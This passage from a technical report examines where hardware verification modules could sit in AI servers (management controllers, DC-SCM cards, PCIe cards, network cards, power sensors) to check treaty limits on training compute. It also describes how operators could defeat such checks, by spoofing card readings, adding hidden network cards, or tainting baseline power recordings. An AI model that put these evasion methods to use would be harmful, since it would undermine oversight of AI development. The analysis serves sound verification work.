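Petrie and Aarne suggest repurposing the server's control module for verification, but warn that its readings may be easier to forge because it is not on the main data path. For the same reason, it cannot access the model's weights, the accelerators' programs or the contents of their messages.

This may not matter much for a limit on the number of accelerators working together, because a BMC can get some evidence about communication without carrying the data itself. NVIDIA's OpenBMC code retrieves the number of bytes that each Ethernet port of a ConnectX network card has sent and received. Busy accelerators with almost no outside traffic are probably not part of a larger training run. If traffic at a thousand servers rose and fell together, those servers would probably be working on the same run.

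These counts leave out NVLink traffic within a rack, and they measure the amount of data moved but not its content. Serving a finished model to users on a large system might be hard to tell apart from some kinds of training.

More detailed readings could narrow the gap. Arm describes a way for a device to store dense measurements in a file, which the BMC collects and forwards without interpreting. An accelerator that recorded its power 1,000 times a second, at two bytes per reading, would produce 16 kilobits per second. Eight accelerators would produce 128 kilobits per second, which even a 400-kilohertz I2C bus could carry. The accelerator's maker would have to add this recording function.

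### Would an operator accept it?

A BMC has more control over a server than almost any other part. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, the DGX B300's controller can turn the system off, change its start-up settings and limit its power. Blocker and colleagues specify commands that cause memory errors so that operators can test how a server handles them. Someone who controlled these functions could interrupt a training run and make the cause look like faulty hardware.

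No government is likely to let a rival's device hold these powers over thousands of its servers. BMC firmware also has a long record of serious security flaws, so even a module built in good faith could give an outside attacker a way in. AMD's accelerator controller needed fixes in 2025 for flaws that could interrupt service or corrupt data.

Read-only access would help, but enforcing it through software permissions is not a strong guarantee against a state. On I2C, a device uses the same two wires to request a reading and to change a setting, so any module that can request readings is electrically able to change settings. The operator could add a filter chip that passes only an agreed list of requests to the bus. The chip would be simple enough for both sides to inspect, although each would have to make sure that the other had not altered it.

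A one-way link from the operator's BMC to the module would protect the operator best, because the module could not send anything back. But it would also be the least convincing to the verifier, because the module could no longer challenge an accelerator to prove its identity and the operator's BMC would choose what to send. For a treaty between rivals, the filter chip seems the better compromise, with the BMC's readings used mainly to check evidence that the module collects elsewhere.

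## Could the replaceable control card serve as the common socket?

Some servers carry the management controller on a removable card, the DC-SCM (Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module), whose connector is an open standard. A verifier could replace this card or add a verification chip to it. The card can collect power readings and identify some of a server's parts, but whether it could reach an accelerator's memory depends on how the server maker wires the board behind the connector. It is also unclear how many AI servers have the card, especially in China.

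### Why the controller moved to a card

Server makers used to put the BMC on the motherboard. A separate card lets them develop management and security hardware independently of the rest of the server, and Cloudflare says it can also reduce the cost of the main board. Intel and other large companies created the standard through the Open Compute Project.

The card also carries two security chips. The root of trust checks the signature on each piece of firmware before allowing it to run. The TPM (trusted platform module) stores keys and measurements, which are hashes of the software the server started with.

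*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete design for such a card, which Lenovo and Cloudflare developed together. The card has a BMC chip running OpenBMC, a separate root of trust, and a small programmable chip that routes signals. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card that instead combines the BMC, root of trust and TPM in one chip from Axiado.

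The Argus card controls how the server starts:

1. The server board supplies power to the card, while most of the board stays off.
2. The root of trust checks its own firmware, then the BMC's, then the host processor's start-up firmware, which is also stored on the card.
3. The BMC reads a small memory chip that identifies the server board.
4. If the BMC recognises the board, the card turns on the board's standby circuits. Otherwise the start-up stops, and the BMC runs in a minimal mode.
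5. The BMC allows the host to switch on.

An operator therefore can't leave the slot empty, but could replace the verification card with an ordinary one, which several companies make.

### The connector, group by group

The card plugs into the server board through the DC-SCI, a 168-contact edge connector in a standard size called 4C+. According to the OpenPOWER Foundation, the connector's extra 28-pin section comes from OCP's network card standard. A slot with a connector of this size therefore doesn't necessarily carry DC-SCI signals.

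The table shows how Nguyen and colleagues use the main signal groups.

| Signal group | What it connects | Possible use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| LTPI | Programmable chips on the card and the server board | Power, reset and alarm signals |
| I2C and I3C | Card to power supplies, voltage regulators, memory modules and drives | Power, temperature and identity of parts |
| SPI and its variants | Host to its start-up firmware, the TPM and the BMC | Hashes of the host's start-up software |
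| USB 2.0 | Host to the BMC and to a port on the card | A faster route for management data |
| PCIe | Host to the BMC | Possibly memory contents |
| JTAG | BMC to programmable chips and processor debugging | Detailed inspection, with a risk of sabotage |
| NC-SI | BMC to the server's network controller | Sending reports out |
| UART | BMC to the host's text console and the board's programmable chip | Start-up messages |

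The I2C and I3C buses are probably the most useful of these. The pin list has places for 20 such buses, although Argus uses five of those places for other signals. Nguyen and colleagues don't name an accelerator among the buses' destinations. Several buses have no fixed purpose, so a server maker could connect one to the accelerator baseboard, but the connector standard doesn't guarantee this.

NC-SI has two data wires in each direction and a 50-megahertz clock, so it carries at most 100 megabits per second each way, which is plenty for a verifier's reports but far too little for training data.

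### How LTPI combines many signals

A server has dozens of simple on/off signals, such as a reset line or an overheating alarm. LTPI (LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface) sends them over shared wires so that each one doesn't need its own pin. A programmable chip on the card reads many signals and sends their states as a stream of bits over one pair of wires. A second pair carries a clock that marks when to read each bit. Another chip on the server board unpacks the stream and sets the matching outputs. Two more pairs do the same in the opposite direction, for a total of eight pins.

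Argus has room for 40 on/off signals on this link, 16 of them urgent. LTPI can also carry whole buses, including I2C and UART. The two chips set a shared clock speed at startup, so a fast card can work with a slower board.

A verifier could record many signals from this one link, but the chip at the far end is part of the operator's server. If the operator reprogrammed that chip, the card could not distinguish a false temperature reading from a real one.

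### Versions and pin-out types

LTPI was the main change from version 1.0 to 2.0, according to the engineering company Antmicro. A 2.0 board that sends its power and reset signals over LTPI presumably won't start with a 1.0 card, which can't receive them.

Version 2.1 changed less. Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023) lists two vertical card shapes, extra functions for boards that hold two separate computers, and a new alternative use for one JTAG pin. Different card shapes are a problem for a verifier even where the pins match. Argus is a horizontal card, while Tahoe is a vertical card 40 millimetres high.

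Pins with several permitted functions cause a more serious incompatibility. *DC-SCI Pin Definition* (2024) lists these functions in order of expected use. Pin B56, for example, can be part of an I2C bus, carry text from the card to the server board, or carry network data from the server board to the card. If the card uses it for text and the board uses it for network data, both will drive the same wire and neither message will get through.

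To address this, OCP defined a common set of choices called Type 1, intended to work with any maker's processors. *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0* (2024), a copy of the pin list on a document-sharing site, appears to limit Type 1 to boards with one to four processors and to exclude boards that hold two computers. The manufacturer Flex (2025) sells one card for version 2.0 and another for version 2.1 with the Type 1 pin-out. Each needs a server with a matching pin-out, so the label "DC-SCM compatible" isn't enough to order the right card.

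The connectors also come in a Type 1 and a Type 2, which are unrelated to the pin-out. Type 2 connectors join several ground contacts together. DC-SCM uses some of those contacts for signals, which a Type 2 connector would short to ground, so Open Compute Project's *OCP NIC Community Update* (2024) warns board makers not to use Type 2 for the card.

The identity check in step 3 partly protects against a mismatch because it happens before the card turns on the board's other circuits. But it works only if the card's firmware includes a description of that board, so a verifier's card would need a description for every server model.

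### Antmicro's reprogrammable card

Antmicro has published an open design for a version 2.1 card that could reduce this work. The card has an NXP processor, which runs OpenBMC, and a Lattice FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration. The FPGA handles the slow signals and acts as the root of trust.

To support a different server, the designers change the FPGA's configuration so that the same card can send each signal where that server needs it. Antmicro also describes an automatic version, in which the server board stores a file describing its own wiring, and the card reads the file and reconfigures its FPGA before the server starts.

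In a demonstration on Intel's Lincoln City server board, the card read temperature sensors and controlled fans over I2C buses carried through LTPI. This shows that the method works for ordinary management signals, but Antmicro tunnelled only I2C and simple on/off signals. It also had to reconfigure the FPGAs on both the server board and the card, so a verifier doing the same would need the cooperation of the server maker or the operator.

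Remapping can correct a difference in wiring, but it can't add a wire that the server maker left out or translate one accelerator maker's commands into another's.

Separately, Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the verification logic on FPGAs because outsiders can audit the configuration and a chip with such a regular structure might be easier to check for hidden changes. Engineers could also load different configurations that do the same job, which would make many kinds of factory sabotage impractical.

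### Which AI servers have the card?

Lenovo's SR680a V3 server, which holds eight accelerators, has a replaceable control card. *System I/O board replacement* identifies this card, the server's system I/O board, as a DC-SCM. However, the accelerators may report to a separate accelerator controller rather than directly to the card.

To match the NVL72's smaller version of the card, a verifier would need a new circuit board and faceplate but could perhaps keep the same electronics. NVIDIA might permit the change, since it already lets customers substitute their own management modules in a Vera Rubin tray. It is unclear how closely those modules follow the published standard.

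Argus has management buses suited to both AMD and Intel processors, and Flex says its cards work with x86 and Arm machines. But a server with AMD processors may hold NVIDIA accelerators, so support for a company's processors doesn't establish that servers with AMD's MI300X or MI355X accelerators, or Intel's Gaudi 3, have the card.

It is also unclear whether any Huawei server, or any other Chinese AI server, has a DC-SCM slot. An inspector could settle this by opening one server of each model. If Huawei's servers lack the slot, an adapter might still be possible. The OpenPOWER Foundation has a design for a board that lets an AC922, an older IBM server, take a version 1.0 card. The board was meant for software development, and designing a similar adapter for a Huawei server would require knowing the pin assignments of Huawei's own management connector.

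OCP has another standard for removable management hardware besides DC-SCM. Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management/Hardware Management Module* lists RunBMC, which has its own pin-out. A server maker could therefore follow open standards and still have no place for a DC-SCM.

### The flexHEG case for this location

Petrie and Aarne give four reasons for putting a flexHEG on the control card: the card is easy to replace, has little effect on the accelerators' performance, already has power data, and might be able to read HBM.

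It is certainly easier to replace than a motherboard or an accelerator's network link. Even so, technicians can't do it while the server is running. Lenovo's *Remove the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* tells them to switch off the server, unplug its cables and take off the rear top cover. A training system the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3 would need about 2,000 eight-accelerator servers. If each replacement took half an hour, the work would take

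2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 hours,

or two and a half weeks for ten technicians working 40 hours a week. That is quick by the standards of arms control.

The claim about performance holds for speed, because no training data has to pass through the card. But a faulty card, like any faulty BMC, can stop the whole server. If 1% of verification cards failed each year, 2,000 servers would have about 20 failures a year, or three in 54 days. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in the same length of time, so occasional card failures would be tolerable. A firmware error that stopped every card at once would be a much greater danger.

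Argus has buses for the power supplies and the server board's voltage regulators. Power data from these buses can show the whole server's consumption, but usually not the consumption of each accelerator, which a verifier might hope to see.

### Could the card read an accelerator's memory?

The DC-SCM connects through the DC-SCI, which carries some PCIe lanes among many other signals, and an ordinary PCIe card will not work in it. Some descriptions make the card sound more like an ordinary add-in card than it is. Petrie and Aarne write that the DC-SCM plugs in "via PCIe" and that, as a PCIe device, it might be configurable to read HBM. Kondapalli and colleagues also describe Tahoe as plugging into a server's PCIe slots.

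The connector has room for seven PCIe lanes.

| Lanes | Which end controls the link | Use in Argus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host | Communication between host and BMC |
| 1 | Card | The BMC's own port for controlling a device |
| 1 | Host | None |
| 4 | Host | None |

Argus connects only two of the seven lanes, and both end at the BMC chip. A different card could use the rest, and Tahoe's block diagram includes lanes that Argus leaves unconnected. But the pins for the group of four can also carry USB, video, Ethernet or a second LTPI link, and a server maker may have chosen one of those or left the pins unused.

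A verification card's access to accelerators also depends on which side controls the PCIe lane. PCIe devices form a tree, and the processor at the top assigns addresses to everything below it. On a lane that the host controls, the verification card would be a device in the host's tree and could send read requests to an accelerator elsewhere in that tree. The lane that the card controls belongs to the BMC's separate tree, which normally doesn't include the host's accelerators.

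Even on a suitable lane, the request must travel through the host or its switches to reach the accelerator, and the operator's software or NVIDIA's confidential computing can block it. The DC-SCI standard fixes the position of the lanes at the card's edge, but it leaves the route beyond to the server maker and does not address blocking.

The link would be slow as well. A sixteen-lane, fifth-generation PCIe link carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so one lane carries 4. Copying the memory of one MI300X would take

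192 gigabytes ÷ 4 gigabytes per second = 48 seconds.

Copying the memory of all eight accelerators in turn would take more than six minutes. If the board provided four lanes, this would fall to about a minute and a half. An accelerator can change most of its memory in that time, so the card could take small random samples but could get a consistent snapshot only if the operator paused the job.

The claim would be fairly easy to test on a particular server. Antmicro's card brings the server's PCIe connection out to an M.2 connector, the kind many small solid-state drives use, so an engineer could attach a test device there and try to read a known pattern from each accelerator's memory. Until someone runs this test on the main server models, a treaty should not rely on the control card for memory evidence.

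### Replacing the card or adding a chip to it

A card built entirely by the verifier would have the most freedom, like any module that takes the BMC's place. It would also hold the host's start-up firmware, so whoever controlled the card could control the first code the host runs. This is more dangerous than being able to switch a server off, because they could alter that code to spy on everything the host does afterwards.

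The signing keys make this hard to resolve. On Argus, the manufacturer permanently programs the root-of-trust chip with the public keys that the chip uses to check firmware. If only the verifier could sign, the operator couldn't fix a security flaw in its own server without the verifier's permission. If only the operator could sign, it could install firmware that reported false readings. The chip could require both signatures, but then either government could delay an urgent repair.

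Adding a verification chip avoids most of this. The operator would keep its own BMC, root of trust and start-up firmware. The new chip would receive a copy of the management signals and perhaps use some spare PCIe lanes. The card would still need a new circuit board, and an NVL72 version would have less room.

Power is unlikely to be a problem. If a Guarantee Processor's consumption were in proportion to its computing power, about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's, it would use

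1,200 watts ÷ 192 ≈ 6 watts.

The connector's four power contacts can carry about 53 watts in total (1.1 amps each at 12 volts), and Argus uses less than 20 watts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that many power supplies can't deliver the full amount in standby, but most servers could probably provide an extra 6 watts.

Argus's root of trust could also make such an arrangement safer for the operator. It can monitor and filter four management buses in real time, including those to the power supplies and voltage regulators. A similar chip could limit the verification chip to read-only requests, so designers wouldn't have to invent a filter.

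The TPM's position is another possible place for the module, because Argus has the TPM on a small removable module, but a chip there receives only what the host sends it. It could record which software the host reported starting, but it would need additional wiring to read the power supply directly. Petrie and Aarne consider existing TPM designs a possible basis for a minimal Guarantee Processor.

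The verification chip would also need its own battery to keep its clock running, because the Argus card's backup battery is on the server board, where the operator could disconnect it.

### The five tests on the control card

The card is a good mechanical attachment point in servers that have a standard slot for it. A fleet would need horizontal and vertical versions, a smaller version for the NVL72, and probably an adapter or a completely different design for servers without the slot.

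The connector supplies enough power for a small verification chip. Its signals are compatible only if the card's version and pin-out match the board's, although an FPGA could handle some differences. Management messages follow the shared protocols that BMCs already use, with the same exceptions for each maker's own sensors and commands.

The control card would provide mostly the same evidence as the BMC, with the same limits. Some servers might also allow access to HBM, but a verifier should not rely on it.

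The card is easy to bypass because it is so standard. Flex supplies an adapter board that lets engineers run its card without a server, and Antmicro suggests that a version of its test board could imitate a server. An operator could put the verification card on such a board, feed it plausible readings, and install a commercial card in the real server. Argus allows the card to check the server board's identity cryptographically, but this check is optional, and an operator might get around it by relaying the challenge to a genuine board.

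Argus has an internal lock, so no one can remove the card without opening the server, but once the lid is off, a technician only has to lift a tab and undo a screw. An optional switch records when someone opens the case, even with the power off, but it depends on the same battery on the server board. The verifier would therefore need a tamper-evident seal around the server and a check that the accelerators inside it are the ones responding to the card.

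## Could the module use a PCIe slot or replace the network card?

A PCIe card is probably the easiest verification module to install in servers from several makers, but it can read an accelerator's memory only if the accelerator maker's driver and the operator's software allow it. A module that replaced the network card would handle the accelerators' traffic with other servers directly, so it would not need permission to read that traffic. But some servers have no network card that a verifier could replace.

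### Card slots, network bays and drive bays

The same PCIe signals reach add-in devices through connectors of different shapes. The three most relevant here are the full-size card slot, the bay for OCP NIC 3.0 (the Open Compute Project's standard for small network cards), and the drive bay. The copying times below assume fifth-generation PCIe and the 192 gigabytes of memory on an AMD MI300X.

| Place | What fits | Usual PCIe lanes | Power from the connector | Time to copy 192 gigabytes |
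|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size slot | A long card, installed with the lid off | 16 | Up to 75 W | 3 seconds |
| OCP NIC 3.0 bay | A small card, usually inserted from outside | Up to 16 | About 80 W | 3 seconds |
| Drive bay | A device shaped like a solid-state drive | 4 | About 25 W | 12 seconds |

All three supply far more than the roughly 6 watts that a small Guarantee Processor might use. Dimensions need the most care with drive bays, because solid-state drives come in several shapes that don't fit each other's bays.

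Petrie and Aarne suggest using the drive slots in NVIDIA's NVL72. Each tray has eight, and operators may not fill them all. One module per tray would serve four accelerators, so a rack would need 18 modules.

In eight-accelerator servers with NVIDIA or AMD chips, the chassis manufacturer decides how many slots there are. Buyers often install a network card for each accelerator, so the number of free slots can differ between two orders of the same model. Intel's Gaudi 3 has its own network ports, which makes a spare slot more likely. Huawei's accelerator cards go into ordinary servers with standard slots, but each card occupies one. It is unclear whether Huawei's larger training servers usually have any free slots.

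### How a PCIe card reads an accelerator's memory

NVIDIA calls its method GPUDirect RDMA. It relies on windows of address space, called BARs, through which one PCIe device can reach another's memory. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes the procedure, which for a verification card would work like this:

1. A program on the host requests a transfer, giving the address and size of a block of accelerator memory.
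2. NVIDIA's software library confirms that the address belongs to an accelerator and supplies the details that identify the block.
3. The card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin the block, which keeps it in place and makes it accessible through a window.
4. NVIDIA's driver returns a list of physical addresses, and the card's driver loads them into the card's DMA engine, a circuit that moves data without help from the host processor.
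5. The card sends ordinary PCIe read requests to those addresses, and the accelerator returns the data.
6. The card's driver releases the block. NVIDIA's driver can also withdraw access earlier, for example when the program frees the memory or exits.

The verifier would therefore have to install a driver on the operator's host, and the operator's program would choose which memory to offer. To stop operators from hiding memory, a treaty might require them to pin all of an accelerator's memory at the start of every job. Keeping memory pinned would also save time, because pinning a block can take milliseconds.

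The window may be too small to read all of an accelerator's memory at once. On one old generation of accelerators, the smallest window was 256 megabytes, of which NVIDIA reserved 32. Some later models have windows of 16 gigabytes or more, but reading 80 gigabytes through a 16-gigabyte window would still take at least five rounds of pinning, and the memory's contents could change between rounds.

Speed is less of a problem if the card only takes samples. Suppose that a developer later hands over what it claims was in memory, and that 1% of the blocks are false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen blocks include at least one false one is

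1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

NVIDIA typically maps the memory in 64-kilobyte pages. If each block is one page, the 300 blocks come to about 19 megabytes, which a sixteen-lane link can carry in a third of a millisecond.

### What can go wrong on the way

GPUDirect RDMA works best when only PCIe switches lie between the card and the accelerator. It still works when the route goes through a host processor, but reads can be very slow on some processors. It may not work reliably when the route crosses from one host processor to another. Many eight-accelerator servers divide their accelerators between two host processors, so a verifier should expect to need at least two cards per server.

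In the NVL72, the host processors exchange data with the accelerators over NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip connection that StorageReview lists at 900 gigabytes per second. If a drive slot connects only to the host processor, a card there depends on that processor to pass on its requests and doesn't receive the instructions the host sends over NVLink-C2C.

A server's IOMMU controls which addresses each device may use. NVIDIA says that operators must turn off its address translation, or set it to pass addresses through unchanged, for GPUDirect RDMA to work. That could let the verification card read and write the host's own memory, which few governments would accept from a rival's device. But if translation stays on, an operator might use it to redirect the card's reads to prepared data.

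Transfers can also fail without an error message. *Jetson-rdma-picoevb not working in x86 PC mode*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes an attempt to move data between an accelerator and a card with a programmable chip. Monitoring tools showed traffic on the right PCIe ports and the driver reported no errors, but the destination contained only zeros. A verification card might record a failure like this as empty memory. To check for this, the verifier could ask the operator's program to write a random pattern to the accelerator and then read it back.

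### Why confidential computing blocks the card

NVIDIA designed confidential computing to stop outside devices from reading a customer's data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists as one goal of the design that interposers on PCIe "cannot leak data or code". The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine, and its driver agrees on a secret key with the accelerator. The accelerator encrypts everything it sends out. Data pass through a shared area of host memory called a bounce buffer, and a card that read this buffer would get only encrypted data.

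NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in this mode. The verifier also loses much of the evidence that might have compensated for the lack of RDMA. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the full mode disables the performance counters and leaves the BMC with only basic information about the accelerator's health.

The mode is optional, so a treaty could forbid it, but it helps protect valuable models from theft, and NVIDIA continues to extend it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for the mode on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus that connects its processors and accelerators. It is unclear whether Rubin allows other companies' devices to read directly while the mode is on.

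Petrie and Aarne expect that NVIDIA may have to relax the restriction anyway, so that protected jobs can run efficiently across several servers. One possible way to do this is TDISP, a protocol for admitting PCIe devices to the protected environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe using TDISP to replace the bounce buffer with an encrypted PCIe link on Blackwell systems with suitable host processors. If NVIDIA let a verification card join in the same way, the encryption could also make it much harder for an operator to forge replies in transit. However, the protected machine would have to accept the card, and the operator controls that machine.

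### AMD, Intel and Huawei

Linux device drivers can share memory with each other through a standard mechanism called dma-buf. NVIDIA supports it on many of its accelerators, and AMD's and Intel's Linux drivers support it too. A verification card could therefore use much of the same driver code with all three makers' accelerators, although the software that requests the memory would differ. NVIDIA's newest accelerators have a mode that blocks other devices from reading their memory this way, but it is less clear whether AMD's newest accelerators do.

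It is also unclear whether Huawei lets another company's PCIe card read an Ascend accelerator's memory. A module on the network could instead request the memory's contents through the RoCE ports on Ascend training accelerators, without using a slot. Huawei's software, which the operator runs, would still have to grant access.

### The Interlock

A PCIe card of this kind is passive, so the accelerator works equally well without it. But the accelerator can't work without Petrie and Aarne's Interlock, which sits on the main data path. The Guarantee Processor reads the data from a buffer inside the Interlock, and in the simplest version it does nothing else. In a stronger version, the Interlock encrypts outgoing data, and the Guarantee Processor decides which other machines receive the key.

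Petrie and Aarne consider putting the Interlock on the accelerator's own silicon, on a small chip beside it, inside the HBM, or in a separate relay or switch. A third party could add only the separate relay to a finished server, and Petrie and Aarne think the NIC is the best candidate. It already carries the traffic between servers and can read HBM. Modern NICs have programmable processors and encryption circuits that work at full network speed. NICs are also typically simpler than a host processor, which gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

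Amazon's Nitro system is a commercial precedent. It uses network cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart, and Amazon installs its own network cards in its NVL72 racks. NVIDIA now gives a similar role to BlueField-4, one of its network processors. Cloud companies use its BlueField Astra software to manage and secure Vera Rubin racks.

Petrie and Aarne explain how Interlocks could verify a cap on the computation used to train one model. Combined with their method for encrypting a cluster's traffic, it would work as follows:

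1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data during the job.
2. Each Guarantee Processor creates a key for its outgoing data and shares it only with approved devices on that list.
3. Each one also keeps a log of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each has performed.
4. When an accelerator sends data, its Interlock attaches the log. The receiving Interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher count for each one already there.
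5. When the model leaves the cluster, the Guarantee Processor signs a certificate that includes the log.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The first accelerator would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Separate entries avoid this and take little space. An entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log of a million accelerators takes

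1,000,000 × 28 = 28 million bytes, or 28 megabytes.

An operator might also save a half-trained model and later load it as ordinary input data to restart the operation count. Petrie and Aarne propose that large inputs should either be approved by an auditor or have been registered some months earlier. They estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months.

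The scheme assumes that each Interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. A NIC can't get this count from network traffic alone. It would need performance counters, the programs sent to the accelerator, or power readings, all of which have weaknesses. A NIC is also only a partial Interlock, because the host can send instructions to the accelerators without going through it.

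### What the NIC misses

Traffic on the scale-up links doesn't pass through the NIC. In the GB300 NVL72, each accelerator can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, while StorageReview lists an 800-gigabit NIC, which can send 100. The ratio is

900 ÷ 100 = 9.

An accelerator can therefore send nine times as much data over links that bypass the NIC as through the NIC itself. Developers usually put the parts of a job that communicate most on these faster links, so in practice an even larger share of the data may bypass the NIC.

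A verifier could still get an upper limit on the computation by treating all the accelerators joined by NVLink as one machine and assuming that they all contributed to everything that leaves it. This would overstate the computation if the operator was running several small jobs in the same rack, but it would not let a large job across many racks appear small.

A job that stays within one rack is another matter, because the NIC might see almost nothing of it. StorageReview gives each Rubin accelerator 35 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second for training, so a rack of 72 could perform at most

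72 × 35 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At that speed, a single rack would take about 460 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, but less than five days to reach 10²⁴. Real jobs would take longer because they run well below peak speed. The NIC's blind spot is therefore tolerable for a cap near 10²⁶ but serious for one near 10²⁴. The blind spot is much larger in Huawei's systems, where the scale-up network can join hundreds of accelerators.

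Even complete network data would need interpretation. Baker and colleagues say it is an open research problem to verify, from the data accelerators exchange, that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared.

### Which servers have a NIC to replace?

The NIC can be a separate part, a chip fixed to a larger board, or a function of the accelerator itself.

| System | Where the scale-out ports are | Could a verifier replace the NIC? |
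|---|---|---|
| Amazon's NVL72 racks | On Amazon's own NICs | Yes, with Amazon's cooperation |
| AMD MI300X servers | Usually on PCIe network cards | Usually |
| NVIDIA HGX B300 | On ConnectX-8 NICs on the accelerator baseboard | Apparently not without changing the baseboard |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | On ConnectX-9 NICs in the tray | Probably only with NVIDIA's permission |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | On the accelerator | No, there is no separate NIC |
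| Huawei Ascend 910 | On the accelerator | No, there is no separate NIC |

The HGX B300 seems to be the clearest example of soldered NICs. Earlier eight-accelerator NVIDIA servers commonly had separate network cards, so a verifier who designed a replacement for those cards would have nowhere to install it in the HGX B300.

On the Vera Rubin NVL72, the restriction may be as much commercial as physical. NVIDIA describes the tray's ConnectX-9 NICs as integrated, which doesn't necessarily mean soldered. But the only network part that Chu and colleagues list as open to substitution is the front-end module, which doesn't carry traffic between accelerators in different racks.

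Intel's and Huawei's ports are built in, so on that route the module could attach only to the cable. A fleet that included Ascend accelerators would therefore need at least two module designs, even if every American server had a replaceable NIC.

### How far the work has got

The existing power-measuring flexHEG prototype does not read memory over PCIe or sit on the network path, and there seems to be no public prototype of a verification NIC. IFP proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to build a mature prototype that would include an Interlock.

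Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers would need 2 to 4 person-years to assess existing NICs and 10 to 40 to design an open Guarantee Processor that could go into future ones. They think the whole system could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until accelerator makers build it in. Large cloud companies would also have to replace their own methods of managing and encrypting their networks, at some cost.

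### The five tests on a passive PCIe card

One circuit design, built on two or three board shapes, could physically fit a large part of a mixed fleet if operators kept a suitable place free. It would physically fit a wider range of servers than any other internal module considered so far.

Power and signals are also the same for every maker. A newer PCIe card generally works in an older slot at a lower speed, so a new generation of servers would not immediately make the card obsolete.

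The protocol test is harder because, although every server could detect the card, reading an accelerator's memory requires support from its driver, and it is unclear whether Huawei provides any. With that support, the card could collect samples of a model's weights and training state, which are among the best evidence available, but it could not observe traffic between accelerators. On an NVIDIA server with confidential computing switched on, the card would currently get no readable memory.

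An operator would have little reason to unplug the card, because it is easier to feed it false data. The operator controls the host software, the address translation and the switches along the route. Petrie and Aarne consider it an open question whether the card's reads can be made more trustworthy. Until they are, the card is better suited to a cloud company that wants to prove its compliance to its own government than to verification between rival states.

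### The five tests on a replacement NIC

A replacement NIC would fit only where the existing one is a separate part. Even there, the replacement might need to be an ordinary card, an OCP NIC 3.0 card or a module specific to one rack design.

A module that replaces the network card has tougher electrical requirements than a passive card. It must send and receive at full network speed, currently up to 800 gigabits per second, and dissipate the resulting heat. A slow or unreliable network card would delay every accelerator in a large training run.

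Ethernet's protocols are public, but the NIC would also have to work with the operator's network software. It would need its own driver support to read memory. NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a ready-made driver module for this, but that driver module is for NVIDIA's own NICs.

For a rule on large training runs, the NIC provides much better evidence than the passive card because it handles the traffic between servers in a cluster. It doesn't depend on the host to report that traffic, though it would miss any traffic that stays on the scale-up links.

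Removing the NIC would cut the server off from the cluster, so an operator would be more likely to add a second one, either in an empty PCIe slot or possibly in a drive bay. Four lanes of fifth-generation PCIe carry 16 gigabytes per second, about a sixth of what an 800-gigabit NIC can handle. The lower bandwidth would slow a hidden training run but might not prevent it, so inspectors would have to fill or seal every unused slot and bay and also monitor the front-end network.

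## Could it stay outside the server?

A verification module outside the server could probably detect a large training run, but it would give only a rough idea of what the accelerators computed. Its main advantage is that power feeds, network cables and racks vary less between makers than boards do, because they have to work with other companies' equipment. NVIDIA's SXM socket only has to accept NVIDIA's modules, whereas data centre owners expect to power servers from several makers in one building and connect them with the same switches. But the further a module is from the accelerators, the more of them share each cable and the less of their work it can observe.

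### Power at a single accelerator

The best-tested power sensor sits just outside the accelerator. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current without touching the wire, around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs in five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models they had not used to fit it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current at the end of each step, when the accelerator updates the model's weights.

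They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The most successful disguise trained only a small set of added weights and mixed these updates with real inference. A classifier fitted to the other three disguises caught this one 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for the drop in current raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

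Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the operator's declared work on one H200 and set an alarm for any current that looked different. In a day of tests, the alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It also went off once in 8.8 hours of declared work. Ansari had complained that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for power monitoring, and this one does. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have

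100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms per hour.

A large training run would set off thousands of alarms together, so a verifier could perhaps ignore isolated ones.

The recording of declared work is the weak point. In one of Kimpson's tests, the alarm's threshold was set from about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to them hid a training run that shared the accelerator with inference. The alarm stayed silent during declared work and still went off for undisguised training, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Inspectors would need to control what the accelerator runs while they make the recording.

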